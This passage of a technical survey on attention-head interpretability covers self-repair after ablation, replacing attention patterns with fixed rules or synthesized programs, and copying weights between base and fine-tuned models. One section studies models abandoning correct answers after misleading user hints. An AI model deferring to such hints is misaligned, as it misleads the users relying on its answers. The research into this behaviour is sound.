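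When a head is removed, a few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In an experiment on Llama 7B, researchers removed a head near the end of the model and examined the 11,008 neurons of the last feed-forward block. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated differed between texts. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

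A different mechanism is backup heads, which contribute more to the answer when the original heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026). Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

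The backups' contribution could rise without preventing the loss, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while freezing the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had added, which suggests that other components adjust when the backups can't. About 80% of the growth in the backups' importance remained when the normalisation was frozen, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

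Self-repair makes the measured drop wrong under some mechanisms but not others. In the anti-erasure example, the head and the neuron's response to it together raise the intact model's logit by $0.3x$, so the measured drop of $0.3x$ is correct and the direct effect overstates the head's contribution. With backup heads, the name movers supply the answer in the intact model, and the backups increase their share only after the name movers are removed, so the drop understates the name movers' contribution.

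### Self-repair in models of different sizes

Removing the same amount of support for an answer can have very different effects in small and large models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed groups of heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They divided the repair that followed into three parts: weaker suppression by the heads that lower the predicted name's score, the net response of all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and the final normalisation.

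In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. Ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so they estimated the effect in each model of removing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits in total.

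| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Remaining drop | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of its logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |

The smaller model did slightly better without the heads, while the larger one lost three quarters of their contribution. Much of the difference arises because the larger model suppresses the right name less, so it has less suppression to release when the heads are removed. The other heads also responded less in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in the OPT models, but they tested only this task and always removed heads in groups.

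A researcher who compared importance scores across these models would conclude that the heads matter only in the larger one, although they supply equal support in both. The problem also occurs when weights are altered but not removed. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia 410M to 4-bit numbers, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54.

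### Whether the network reacts to the damage

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" is part of the intact model's normal operation, not a response to a detected fault. In each of their four models, they varied the strength of the signal from one or two important neurons and measured what 81 later units contributed to the verdict of true or false. If a unit switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay level and then jump. For 68 of the units, the contribution instead changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and for 52 of these it rose as the signal weakened.

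Seven of the ten later heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small's name task behaved the same way. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' results, because the backup heads in that study already contributed 0.57 logits before any removal and responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. Both findings suggest that the later heads respond to how much of the signal is present.

The importance of normalisation depends on the edit. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. But they swapped a neuron's value for its value on the opposite statement, which need not shorten the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda removed the outputs of whole heads, which usually does. Zeroing a head's weights also removes its output, so normalisation should matter more there than in Ahmad and colleagues'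 experiment.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job because each layer may treat the residual stream as a draft of the answer and correct whatever is still wrong. A later head would then do what an earlier one left undone. In support of this, they found that backup heads start moving names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They also found evidence against it, since the model doesn't seem to compensate for removing induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. A small drop is therefore more ambiguous for some kinds of head than for others.

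### An invented example in which the errors cancel

The following numbers are invented. A model prefers the right name to the wrong one by 3.00 logits, and one head contributes 0.50 of this directly. A researcher sets the head's output weights to zero. A later head has never received this value before and now contributes 0.30 less than usual, while backup heads contribute 0.30 more. The new logit difference is

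$$3.00 - 0.50 - 0.30 + 0.30 = 2.50$$

The importance score is 0.50, equal to the head's direct effect. The self-repair formula gives −0.50 − (−0.50) = 0, the same result as if no later component had responded.

If the researcher replaces zero with a constant that favours neither name and doesn't disturb the later head, and the backups respond as before, the score falls to 0.20. If the researcher instead keeps the zero and freezes the backups, the score rises to 0.80.

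## Replacing a head's attention pattern with a fixed rule

Deleting a head removes two things at once: the pattern that determines which tokens it reads from, and the content it copies from them. To separate the two, researchers discard the query and key half of the head and take its attention pattern from elsewhere. The value and output weights stay, so the head's term in the layer's output changes from $A^h X W_V^h W_O^h$ to

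$$P^h X W_V^h W_O^h$$

where $P^h$ is the substitute pattern. The head no longer uses $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$, so deleting them has no further effect. (With grouped-query attention, the key slice has to stay for the other heads in the group.)

The crudest way to replace a head's attention pattern with a fixed rule is to zero W_Q or W_K, which usually makes the attention uniform. A better constant pattern might be "attend to the previous token" or the head's average pattern over many texts. The rule can also be a program that uses the words of the text, for instance to attend from a verb to its subject. But such a program has no access to the residual stream, from which the learned head computes its queries and keys.

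In the two-head example, replacing the attention shares of 3/4 and 1/4 with constants of 0.7 and 0.3 would change what head 1 writes at token 2 only slightly, from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.4, 1.4).

If $S$ is the model's performance, the cost of deleting a head splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{deleted}} = (S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{rule}}) + (S_{\text{rule}} - S_{\text{deleted}})$$

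The first bracket is how much performance drops when the fixed rule replaces the learned pattern. The second is how much the head still contributes when it follows the rule. If only the second is large, the head is useful even without its learned pattern. If both are close to zero, replacing the pattern does little harm, but neither does deleting the head.

### Average patterns in BERT and its relatives

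Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every head's attention pattern with that head's average pattern in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze the models' weights and, for each of six tasks, trained a small classifier on the internal vectors. They also moved the separator tokens to fixed positions so that a constant pattern could attend to them.

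Scores fell by 8% on average relative to the intact models, and never by more than 20%. Replacing only the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the text made almost no difference. The models that performed best when intact lost the most.

For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also tried other patterns, including all zeros, which deletes the heads. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Intact | Average pattern | Each token attends to itself | All heads deleted |
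|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

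The two parts of the performance loss from deletion vary a lot between tasks. For finding names, deletion lowers performance by 0.35, and only 0.03 of that comes from losing the learned patterns. The task requires information from neighbouring words, and a constant pattern supplies most of it. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, deletion lowers performance by only 0.12, and 0.09 of that comes from losing the learned patterns.

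The classifier learned each task after the replacement, so it could adapt to the altered vectors. Its scores therefore show what information the vectors still contain, which is a more lenient test than asking the model for its usual output. The models did worse at predicting hidden words, their original training task. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 (in natural logarithms), so perplexity grew 2.7 to 4.5 times. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task. As evidence, they report that log perplexity rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. However, ELECTRA was also much worse at predicting words before the replacement, so its performance had less room to fall.

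### Programs written by a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced patterns with short Python programs. They worked with BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3.2 family. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extraction. They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded every head's attention patterns.
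2. Writing. They summarised each head's strongest links between tokens in a prompt and asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix. The language model then saw where its program had done best and worst, and revised it once.
3. Ranking. They scored the programs by their overlap with the real patterns on other stories, and gave each head the best program in the whole library, whichever head it was originally for.
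4. Substitution. They inserted the programs' patterns into the running model, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best.

The library contained 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150 to produce. Some heads are easy to describe. For example, in a sample prompt about head 1 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, every listed token puts at least 96% of its attention on itself.

The overlap score is the intersection over union of the real pattern $A$ and the program's pattern $\hat{A}$:

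$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Each row of both matrices sums to 1. If the program misplaces a share $\delta$ of the attention on average, then for $n$ tokens the numerator is $n(1-\delta)$ and the denominator is $n(1+\delta)$, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}$$

At token 2 of the example, head 1 puts 0.75 of its attention on the first token, while the rule "attend to the first token" puts all of it there, so the overlap is 0.75/1.25 = 60%.

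The best programs had a mean overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. At these overlaps, about 18%, 15% and 12% of a head's attention is in the wrong place. BERT's heads were harder to imitate, perhaps because they can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. An appendix gives lower means for the best programs, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and Hayes and colleagues don't explain the difference.

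A program written for another head fitted better than the head's own for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, the heads' own programs had a mean overlap of only 28%. The language model was therefore not very good at explaining a particular head from its data. The overlaps depend mostly on having many common patterns to choose from.

Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. This test again used TinyStories, the same kind of text that the programs were derived from.

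### Wrong programs and deleted heads

Hayes and colleagues compared this effect with two baselines, replacing the same heads in the same order. In one, they gave each head a random program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads. In the other, they set the heads' output to zero. This did far less damage than the wrong programs, but more than the right ones in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested.

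Like uniform attention, a wrong pattern can be much worse than deleting the head, because the head may copy large values that it normally ignores. Doing better than the wrong programs is therefore easy, and deletion is the more useful comparison.

Zeroing a head also removes its average output, which some programs preserve. In models that begin every text with the same marker, a program that always attends to the first token makes the head write the same vector at every position. This constant vector could account for some of the programs' advantage over zeroing, and comparing the programs with mean ablation would show how much.

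### Why deletion and programs tie in TinyLlama

In TinyLlama, replacing heads' attention patterns with programs and deleting the heads had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were affected. After that, the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the heads with the best-fitting programs are largely attention sinks. A one-line program can reproduce a sink's pattern almost perfectly. If the value at the first token is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing with either its learned pattern or the program, so deleting it has almost the same effect as replacing its pattern.

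This explanation fits the curves, though measuring the vectors these heads write would test it more directly. It also exposes a problem with replacing heads in order of fit. The overlap score measures only how well a program predicts where a head attends, not what the head copies from there. The easiest heads to imitate may contribute little, so the first replacements can succeed even if we learn little from them about how the model works.

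The same problem affects the results on six question-answering benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy after replacing 30% to 40% of heads, and conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads instead gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs preserve some of what the heads do, at least in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

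### Average patterns introduced during training

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, wanted to reduce the compute needed for training by no longer computing queries and keys for some heads. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads on educational web pages. Halfway through, they measured every head's attention patterns on 32 texts of 4,096 tokens. They then used a fixed average pattern in the heads whose patterns varied least and continued training, still updating the value and output weights of those heads.

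Averages and variances belong together here. Let $\bar{A}$ be the head's average pattern and $P$ any constant pattern. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A - P \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert A - \bar{A} \rVert^2 + \lVert P - \bar{A} \rVert^2$$

because $A - \bar{A}$ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes. The error is smallest when $P = \bar{A}$, and what remains is the variance of the pattern. The variance therefore measures how well the best constant can imitate the head.

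To save memory, Li and colleagues stored each average approximately, as one preference $\alpha$ for each position and one preference $\rho$ for each distance:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\bigr) \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

The selected heads put an average of only 0.023% of their attention on the first token and spread the rest widely, so they were not attention sinks. A head that spreads its attention over thousands of tokens gives each a tiny share, so the shares can't vary much in absolute terms. Selecting heads for low variance can therefore give quite different heads from selecting for high overlap with a program, even though both properties make a head easy to imitate.

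Giving 25% of heads fixed patterns raised final perplexity by 0.768% compared with an ordinary model, and giving 50% fixed patterns raised it by 2.492%, averaged over three training runs. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

A second set of runs compared this with deletion and with a random choice of heads. The table gives the rise in perplexity after the same amount of training text.

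| Change at the midpoint | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average pattern for the heads that vary least | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Deletion of the same heads | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Average pattern for random heads in the same layers | 1.28% | 3.63% |

The choice of heads affects performance more than whether they are given a fixed pattern or deleted. At 25% of heads, keeping them with a fixed pattern avoids less than a fifth of the performance loss from deleting them. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues used Michel and colleagues' gradient score to choose which heads to delete, and it picked a partly different set. Deleting those heads reduced performance less than fixing the patterns of the low-variance heads. A head whose pattern can be constant is therefore not necessarily the best one to remove.

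### Why these figures differ from edits to a finished model

The 0.768% for averages can't be compared directly with the 16% for programs, because Li and colleagues' model had 2,500 further training updates in which to adapt, while Hayes and colleagues tested finished models immediately after editing them. The baselines also differ. Li and colleagues compare the altered model with a separate copy that trained normally to the end, whereas an edited finished model is usually compared with the same model before the edit.

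Li and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation by fixing 25% of heads at different points in one training run:

| Training completed before the change | Updates left | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,750 | 0.724% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.662% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 0.936% |
| 100% | 0 | 8.168% |

The last row is the closest to editing a finished model, and its final increase in perplexity is about twelve times that of the replacement at the midpoint. Even at the midpoint, perplexity rose by about 5.1% immediately after the replacement and came down only with further training. The 8.168% still isn't directly comparable with the 16%, because the models, texts and selected heads differ.

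Adaptation can also change which heads look replaceable. Replacing a set of heads chosen by a different selection method degraded performance less at first (4.1% instead of 5.1%) but more after adaptation (0.79% instead of 0.67%). Adaptation makes the exact pattern less important too. Li and colleagues tried five kinds of fixed pattern, including one with random preferences for positions and distances. With 25% of heads replaced, the final degradation was between 0.66% and 0.78% for all five. The rest of the model apparently learns to work with almost any stable pattern, so a small final degradation is weak evidence that the average pattern describes what the head did before.

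Li and colleagues also replaced attention patterns in an already trained model, Qwen3-4B, without further training. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points with 10% of heads replaced, 1.79 with 20% and 4.79 with 30%. At 30%, accuracy fell by 11.3 points on yes/no questions about a passage and by 1.3 points on questions about everyday physical tasks.

### Inputs outside the test data

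If replacing a head's learned attention pattern with a fixed rule in a trained model hurts performance only a little, and deleting the head hurts it much more, then performance depends on the head but not on the details of its learned pattern, at least on the texts tested. The head's own weights may still compute something more general that those texts rarely require.

Most words in natural text are predictable from nearby context, so average performance on it would barely drop if a head that retrieves distant information were lost. *DuoAttention* (2024) limits some heads to attending to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. To find heads that tolerate this, it trains on long inputs containing hidden passkeys and measures the error only where the model has to repeat them.

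In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch with random attention patterns that never changed. How well these models did depended on the task. They matched ordinary transformers on ten-digit addition and on classifying reviews, but when they had to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, their accuracy was 11%, compared with 100% for ordinary transformers. When Dong and colleagues instead froze the query and key weights at random values but let the patterns depend on the text, accuracy was 97%. Retrieval therefore needs attention patterns that depend on the text, but the query and key weights don't have to be trained.

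A simplified attention pattern can also stop matching the original model on new inputs from the same task. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. When they reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly, the predictions often differed, so a researcher relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring token, matched the original on new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting than in training, and so would have led the researcher to overestimate the original there.

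Li and colleagues found a large difference in recall between models with similar perplexity. They trained several of their models to recall values from lists of eight pairs, and all reached over 99.5% accuracy. On lists of 64 pairs, the model with 25% of its attention patterns fixed averaged 54.4% and the ordinary model 26.2%, although fixing the patterns had raised perplexity by about 1.5%. The advantage didn't extend to longer texts with eight pairs, and it didn't appear consistently when they fixed the patterns after the model had learned the task.

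An attention pattern may help predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't need it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares many models trained on the same tasks. Attention patterns that tracked violations of a rule predicted which models would generalise by hierarchical structure, even though causal tests suggested that these patterns hindered that behaviour.

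Simple rules can work throughout some small models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang (not the Huang who ran the sweep of GPT-2 small), Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated whole transformers into a simple programming language, removed the parts that had little effect, and replaced learned components with basic operations such as "attend to tokens identical to this one". They counted a translation as faithful if it gave the same predictions as the model at every scored position in at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced short programs for models that could handle longer inputs than those in training, and failed for models that couldn't. The models were small and the tasks were artificial, such as copying sequences and matching brackets, so it's unclear whether the link between handling longer inputs and having a short program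 holds in large language models.

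## Copying a head's weights from one model into another

Researchers can replace part of a head with a simpler fixed rule or with the matching part of another model. They copy from another model to find out whether that head's weights account for a difference in behaviour between the two models.

Copying a head's weights requires two models with the same architecture, usually a base model and a version of it that has been trained further (fine-tuned). Given the same prompt, the two can behave differently only because their weights differ. The researcher copies one head's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, leaves the other weights unchanged, and measures how much of the behaviour learned in fine-tuning appears.

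### Copied outputs and copied weights

An older method, cross-model activation patching, runs two models on the same prompt and copies a component's output from one run into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method and compared a base model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text describes. The fine-tuned versions still used the base model's mechanism, and fine-tuning had made it work better.

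Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that copying a head's output can't reveal whether the head only passes on what earlier layers have computed.

Copying its weights isolates the head's own contribution. Let $f_B$ and $f_T$ be the functions that a head computes with its base weights and its fine-tuned weights, and let $X_B$ and $X_T$ be the inputs it receives in the two models. The difference between its outputs is

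$$f_T(X_T) - f_B(X_B) = \bigl[f_T(X_B) - f_B(X_B)\bigr] + \bigl[f_T(X_T) - f_T(X_B)\bigr]$$

A head's output can differ between the two models because its weights differ and because its inputs differ. Copying the head's weights into the base model produces only the effect of the weights, acting on the base model's inputs, while copying the head's output produces both effects.

The table uses a simple invented example, a head that multiplies its input by a single weight. In each row, the head outputs 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The last three columns give its output after each kind of copy.

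| What fine-tuning changed | Weight | Input | Tuned output into base model | Tuned weight into base model | Base weight into tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head's weight | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only its input | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the output gives 1 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the cases. Copying the fine-tuned weight into the base model identifies the first case but gives 0 in both of the others. Only copying the base weight into the fine-tuned model shows whether the head's weight changed in a way that matters when the head receives the right input.

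### The Weight Patching operator

Sun and colleagues built their Weight Patching method on copies from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Let $\Theta_c$ be the set of weights that belong to component $c$. The patched model has the weights

$$\theta_p^{\text{patched}} = \begin{cases} \theta_p^{T} & \text{if } p \in \Theta_c \\ \theta_p^{B} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and it runs on the same prompt as the base model. To copy several components at once, a researcher uses the union of their sets.

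The set of weights for head $h$ contains only the query and output slices, $W_Q[:,I_h]$ and $W_O[I_h,:]$, because heads may share their keys and values. In Llama 3.2 3B, the study's main model, three heads share each set of keys and values.

Sun and colleagues also copy single neurons from the feed-forward blocks. A neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, which determine when and how strongly it is active, and one set of output weights, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. The method copies all three sets, whereas for a head it does not copy the key and value weights.

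### Measuring how much of the gap a copy closes

The behaviour in this study is following instructions about format, such as writing only in capital letters, using no commas, or putting a title in double angle brackets. The probability of a single next token is a poor measure of this, because the model has to keep obeying the instruction throughout a long answer. Sun and colleagues instead look for an internal sign that the model has registered the instruction, which they construct in four steps:

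1. They run the fine-tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it.
2. At one chosen token position, they subtract the second residual stream vector from the first and average the differences over all prompts. This gives a direction $v$ for each layer.
3. They add each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream and keep the layer where this best restores instruction-following. In the 3B model, this is layer 17 of 28.
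4. For any model $M$ and prompt $x$, they measure the similarity $F(M, x)$ between the residual stream at that layer and position and the direction $v$.

The restoration score of a component is the share of the gap between the two models that the copy closes:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{patched}}, x) - F(M_B, x)}{F(M_T, x) - F(M_B, x)}\right]$$

For example, if the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after the copy, copying the component closes 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the gap.

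The direction is a reasonable measure because adding it to the base model changes what the model writes. On some tasks, the base model with the direction added followed the instruction slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did. Sun and colleagues also ranked components in Llama 3.1 8B by how close copying each one brought the model's output probabilities to the fine-tuned model's, and found nearly the same top components.

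The experiment covered only six of the instruction types in its benchmark, IFEval, because the directions for the others were too weak. The results may not hold for instructions that the model doesn't represent with a strong direction. The formula averages ratios, so a few prompts on which the two models barely differ can strongly affect the score.

### A first-order estimate

Testing every component exactly requires a separate evaluation for each. That is manageable for the 672 heads in Llama 3.2 3B but not for its 229,376 neurons, so Sun and colleagues estimate the scores from gradients.

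Instead of copying the slice all at once, imagine moving it gradually from its base values to its fine-tuned values. Let $\Delta\theta_p = \theta_p^T - \theta_p^B$, and let $F(s)$ be the similarity when each weight in the slice equals $\theta_p^B + s\,\Delta\theta_p$. Then $F(0)$ belongs to the base model and $F(1)$ to the patched model. A straight-line approximation gives $F(1) - F(0) \approx F'(0)$, and by the chain rule

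$$F'(0) = \sum_{p \in \Theta_c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F(M_B, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

Dividing by the gap between the two models gives the estimated score. The gradient-based estimate for deleting a head works the same way, except that the output slice moves to zero instead of to another model's values.

One backward pass provides the gradients for all components, so the estimate takes seconds. The table gives averages over the six tasks, run on three consumer graphics cards. The overlap is the share of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons from the exact calculation that the estimate also finds.

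| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in the top 20 heads | 66.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Time for heads, exact | 385 s | 1,100 s | 3,097 s |
| Time for heads, estimated | 4 s | 5 s | 16 s |
| Overlap in the top 1,000 neurons | 80.1% | 53.3% | 49.0% |
| Time for neurons, exact | 25 hours | 5.6 days | 20.4 days |
| Time for neurons, estimated | 6 s | 5 s | 28 s |

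In the 3B model, the top 20 heads by the estimate and the top 20 by the exact test have about 13 heads in common on average, while two random lists would usually share one or none. The estimate is therefore good enough to choose candidates for exact tests, but it misses about a third of the top heads. The exact test for heads takes less than an hour even in the largest model, so there is little reason to rely on the estimate alone.

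Both versions score components one at a time, so they can miss groups that work only together. Sun and colleagues found such groups among the early neurons, where removing a fairly small set could suddenly destroy the ability to follow instructions, even though no single neuron accounted for it.

### Heads that are necessary but restore little

When Sun and colleagues copied outputs (activation patching), the highest-scoring components were mostly heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. When they copied weights instead (Weight Patching), the highest scores shifted towards neurons in the early layers.

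They then tested the top components on the model's actual answers. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest sharply reduced the fine-tuned model's ability to follow the instruction, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons found with Weight Patching did more damage, and copying them restored much more. In one example, the base model wrote in capital letters after receiving the neurons but not after receiving the heads. The general pattern also held in the two larger Llama models and in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

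Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores the ability to register an instruction mainly in early neurons, and that the middle heads collect this information and pass it on. To check the connection, they used gradients to trace the earlier neurons that supply each of the 20 top-ranked heads. In the 3B model, Weight Patching had also directly found an average of 35% of the traced neurons. This overlap is far above chance, but the two methods aren't independent, since both multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same similarity measure.

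The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven. The experiments copy complete neurons but only two of a head's four slices, the query and the output. Restoring the same percentage of each copies about four times as many weights for neurons as for heads, because the 3B model has about 2.1 billion weights in its neurons and 0.5 billion in those two slices of its heads. A head that restores little in the base model could also belong to either the second or the third row of the invented example. Its weights may not have changed in any way that matters, or they may have changed but depend on an input that the base model lacks.

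### A test by merging models

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models, which gives an outside check on whether they identify useful weights. They took three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, specialised in programming, mathematics and following instructions. For each component, they mixed the specialists' weight changes in proportion to their restoration scores:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}^{c} = \theta_B^{c} + \sum_k \alpha_k^{c}\,\Delta\theta_k^{c}, \qquad \alpha_k^{c} = \frac{\max(s_k^{c}, 0)}{\sum_m \max(s_m^{c}, 0)}$$

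Here $s_k^c$ is the score of component $c$ in specialist $k$. If no specialist has a positive score, all get equal weight.

The six tests of the merged models included two of programming, two of mathematics, one of general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. This method beat the other merging methods on the six-test average for three of the four combinations. The last two columns of the table show the averages without IFEval.

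| Specialists merged | Weight Patching, six tests | Best other method, six tests | Weight Patching, without IFEval | Best other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Programming and mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

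The whole advantage comes from IFEval, the instruction test. The merged model for programming and instructions reached 54.0 on it, compared with 40.3 for plain averaging and 35.5 for the instruction specialist. On the other five tests combined, another method did better every time. The scores therefore seem useful for preserving instruction-following, but there is no evidence here that they locate other abilities equally well. The results also provide little evidence about heads alone, because the method merges heads and neurons together.

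### Copying weights for following wrong hints

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, copied weights in the opposite direction, from the base model into the fine-tuned one. They studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B." Language models often abandon a correct answer after such a hint, and researchers have tended to blame this on the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

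A few heads play a large part in making a model switch its answer when given a hint. In three models, Gupta and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest effects and replaced their outputs at the last token with their outputs for the same question without a hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, in examples that mostly weren't used to select the heads. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

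If assistant training had built this mechanism into the heads' weights, restoring the base weights should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues tested this with six heads. Three were "readers", which attend most strongly to the letter of the hinted option. The other three were "writers", which have a large effect on the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. The researchers copied the query and output weights of the readers, the writers or both from the base model into the fine-tuned model. In other runs, they copied one whole attention layer. One of the fine-tuned models was a version of Tulu 3 8B that had been trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model only on example answers.

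| Weights copied | Into | Share of hints followed before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights of the heads, or of one attention layer | Tulu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Base weights of the heads, or of one attention layer | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Tulu's feed-forward blocks in the first two layers | Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Tulu's first twelve layers | Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.21 | 0.90 |

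The first two rows show almost no change. Copying the key and value weights in Tulu made no difference either. Gemma started at 1.00 because Gupta and colleagues tested it on questions where it had already followed the hint, so its rate could not rise.

The last two rows are the positive control. Without them, the null result could mean that copied weights never have an effect in this setting. Like Sun and colleagues' results, they suggest that the early layers matter. But the control is much cruder than the main test, since the two feed-forward blocks contain 56 times as many weights as the query and output slices of six heads. It also improved accuracy without hints. The questions used the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which the base model handles badly, and without a hint it answered only 3% of the questions correctly. Copying the two blocks raised this to 22%, and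 copying twelve layers raised it to 72%, close to Tulu's own 74%. Copying the early layers may mainly enable the model to answer in this format.

Copying the fine-tuned heads into the base model would also be weak evidence here, because the base model rarely answers correctly and so has few correct answers to lose.

Tests of base models in plain text also suggest that the mechanism predates assistant training. On questions that both models answered correctly without a hint, the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave in to 75% of the hints and its instruction-tuned version to 58%. Five of the six base models gave in more often than their fine-tuned versions in this format, though one of those five differences could be due to chance.

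### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

The heads' own weights may not have changed much, but how strongly the models follow hints does change during later training. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, another family of open models, are trained on preferred and rejected answers and then, in a final stage, with reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues compared the models before and after this final stage and found that a hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer grew in 12 of 13 comparisons.

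To find out where the increase came from, they exchanged attention patterns. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) had used an earlier version of this method on sentences like the one about Mary and John, inserting each head's pattern from a fine-tuned model into the original and measuring the change in the logit difference. Gupta and colleagues instead exchanged the patterns of all heads in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader head. One model ran with the patterns that the other, the donor, had produced on the same prompt, and computed everything else with its own weights. If $S$ is the hint's effect, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

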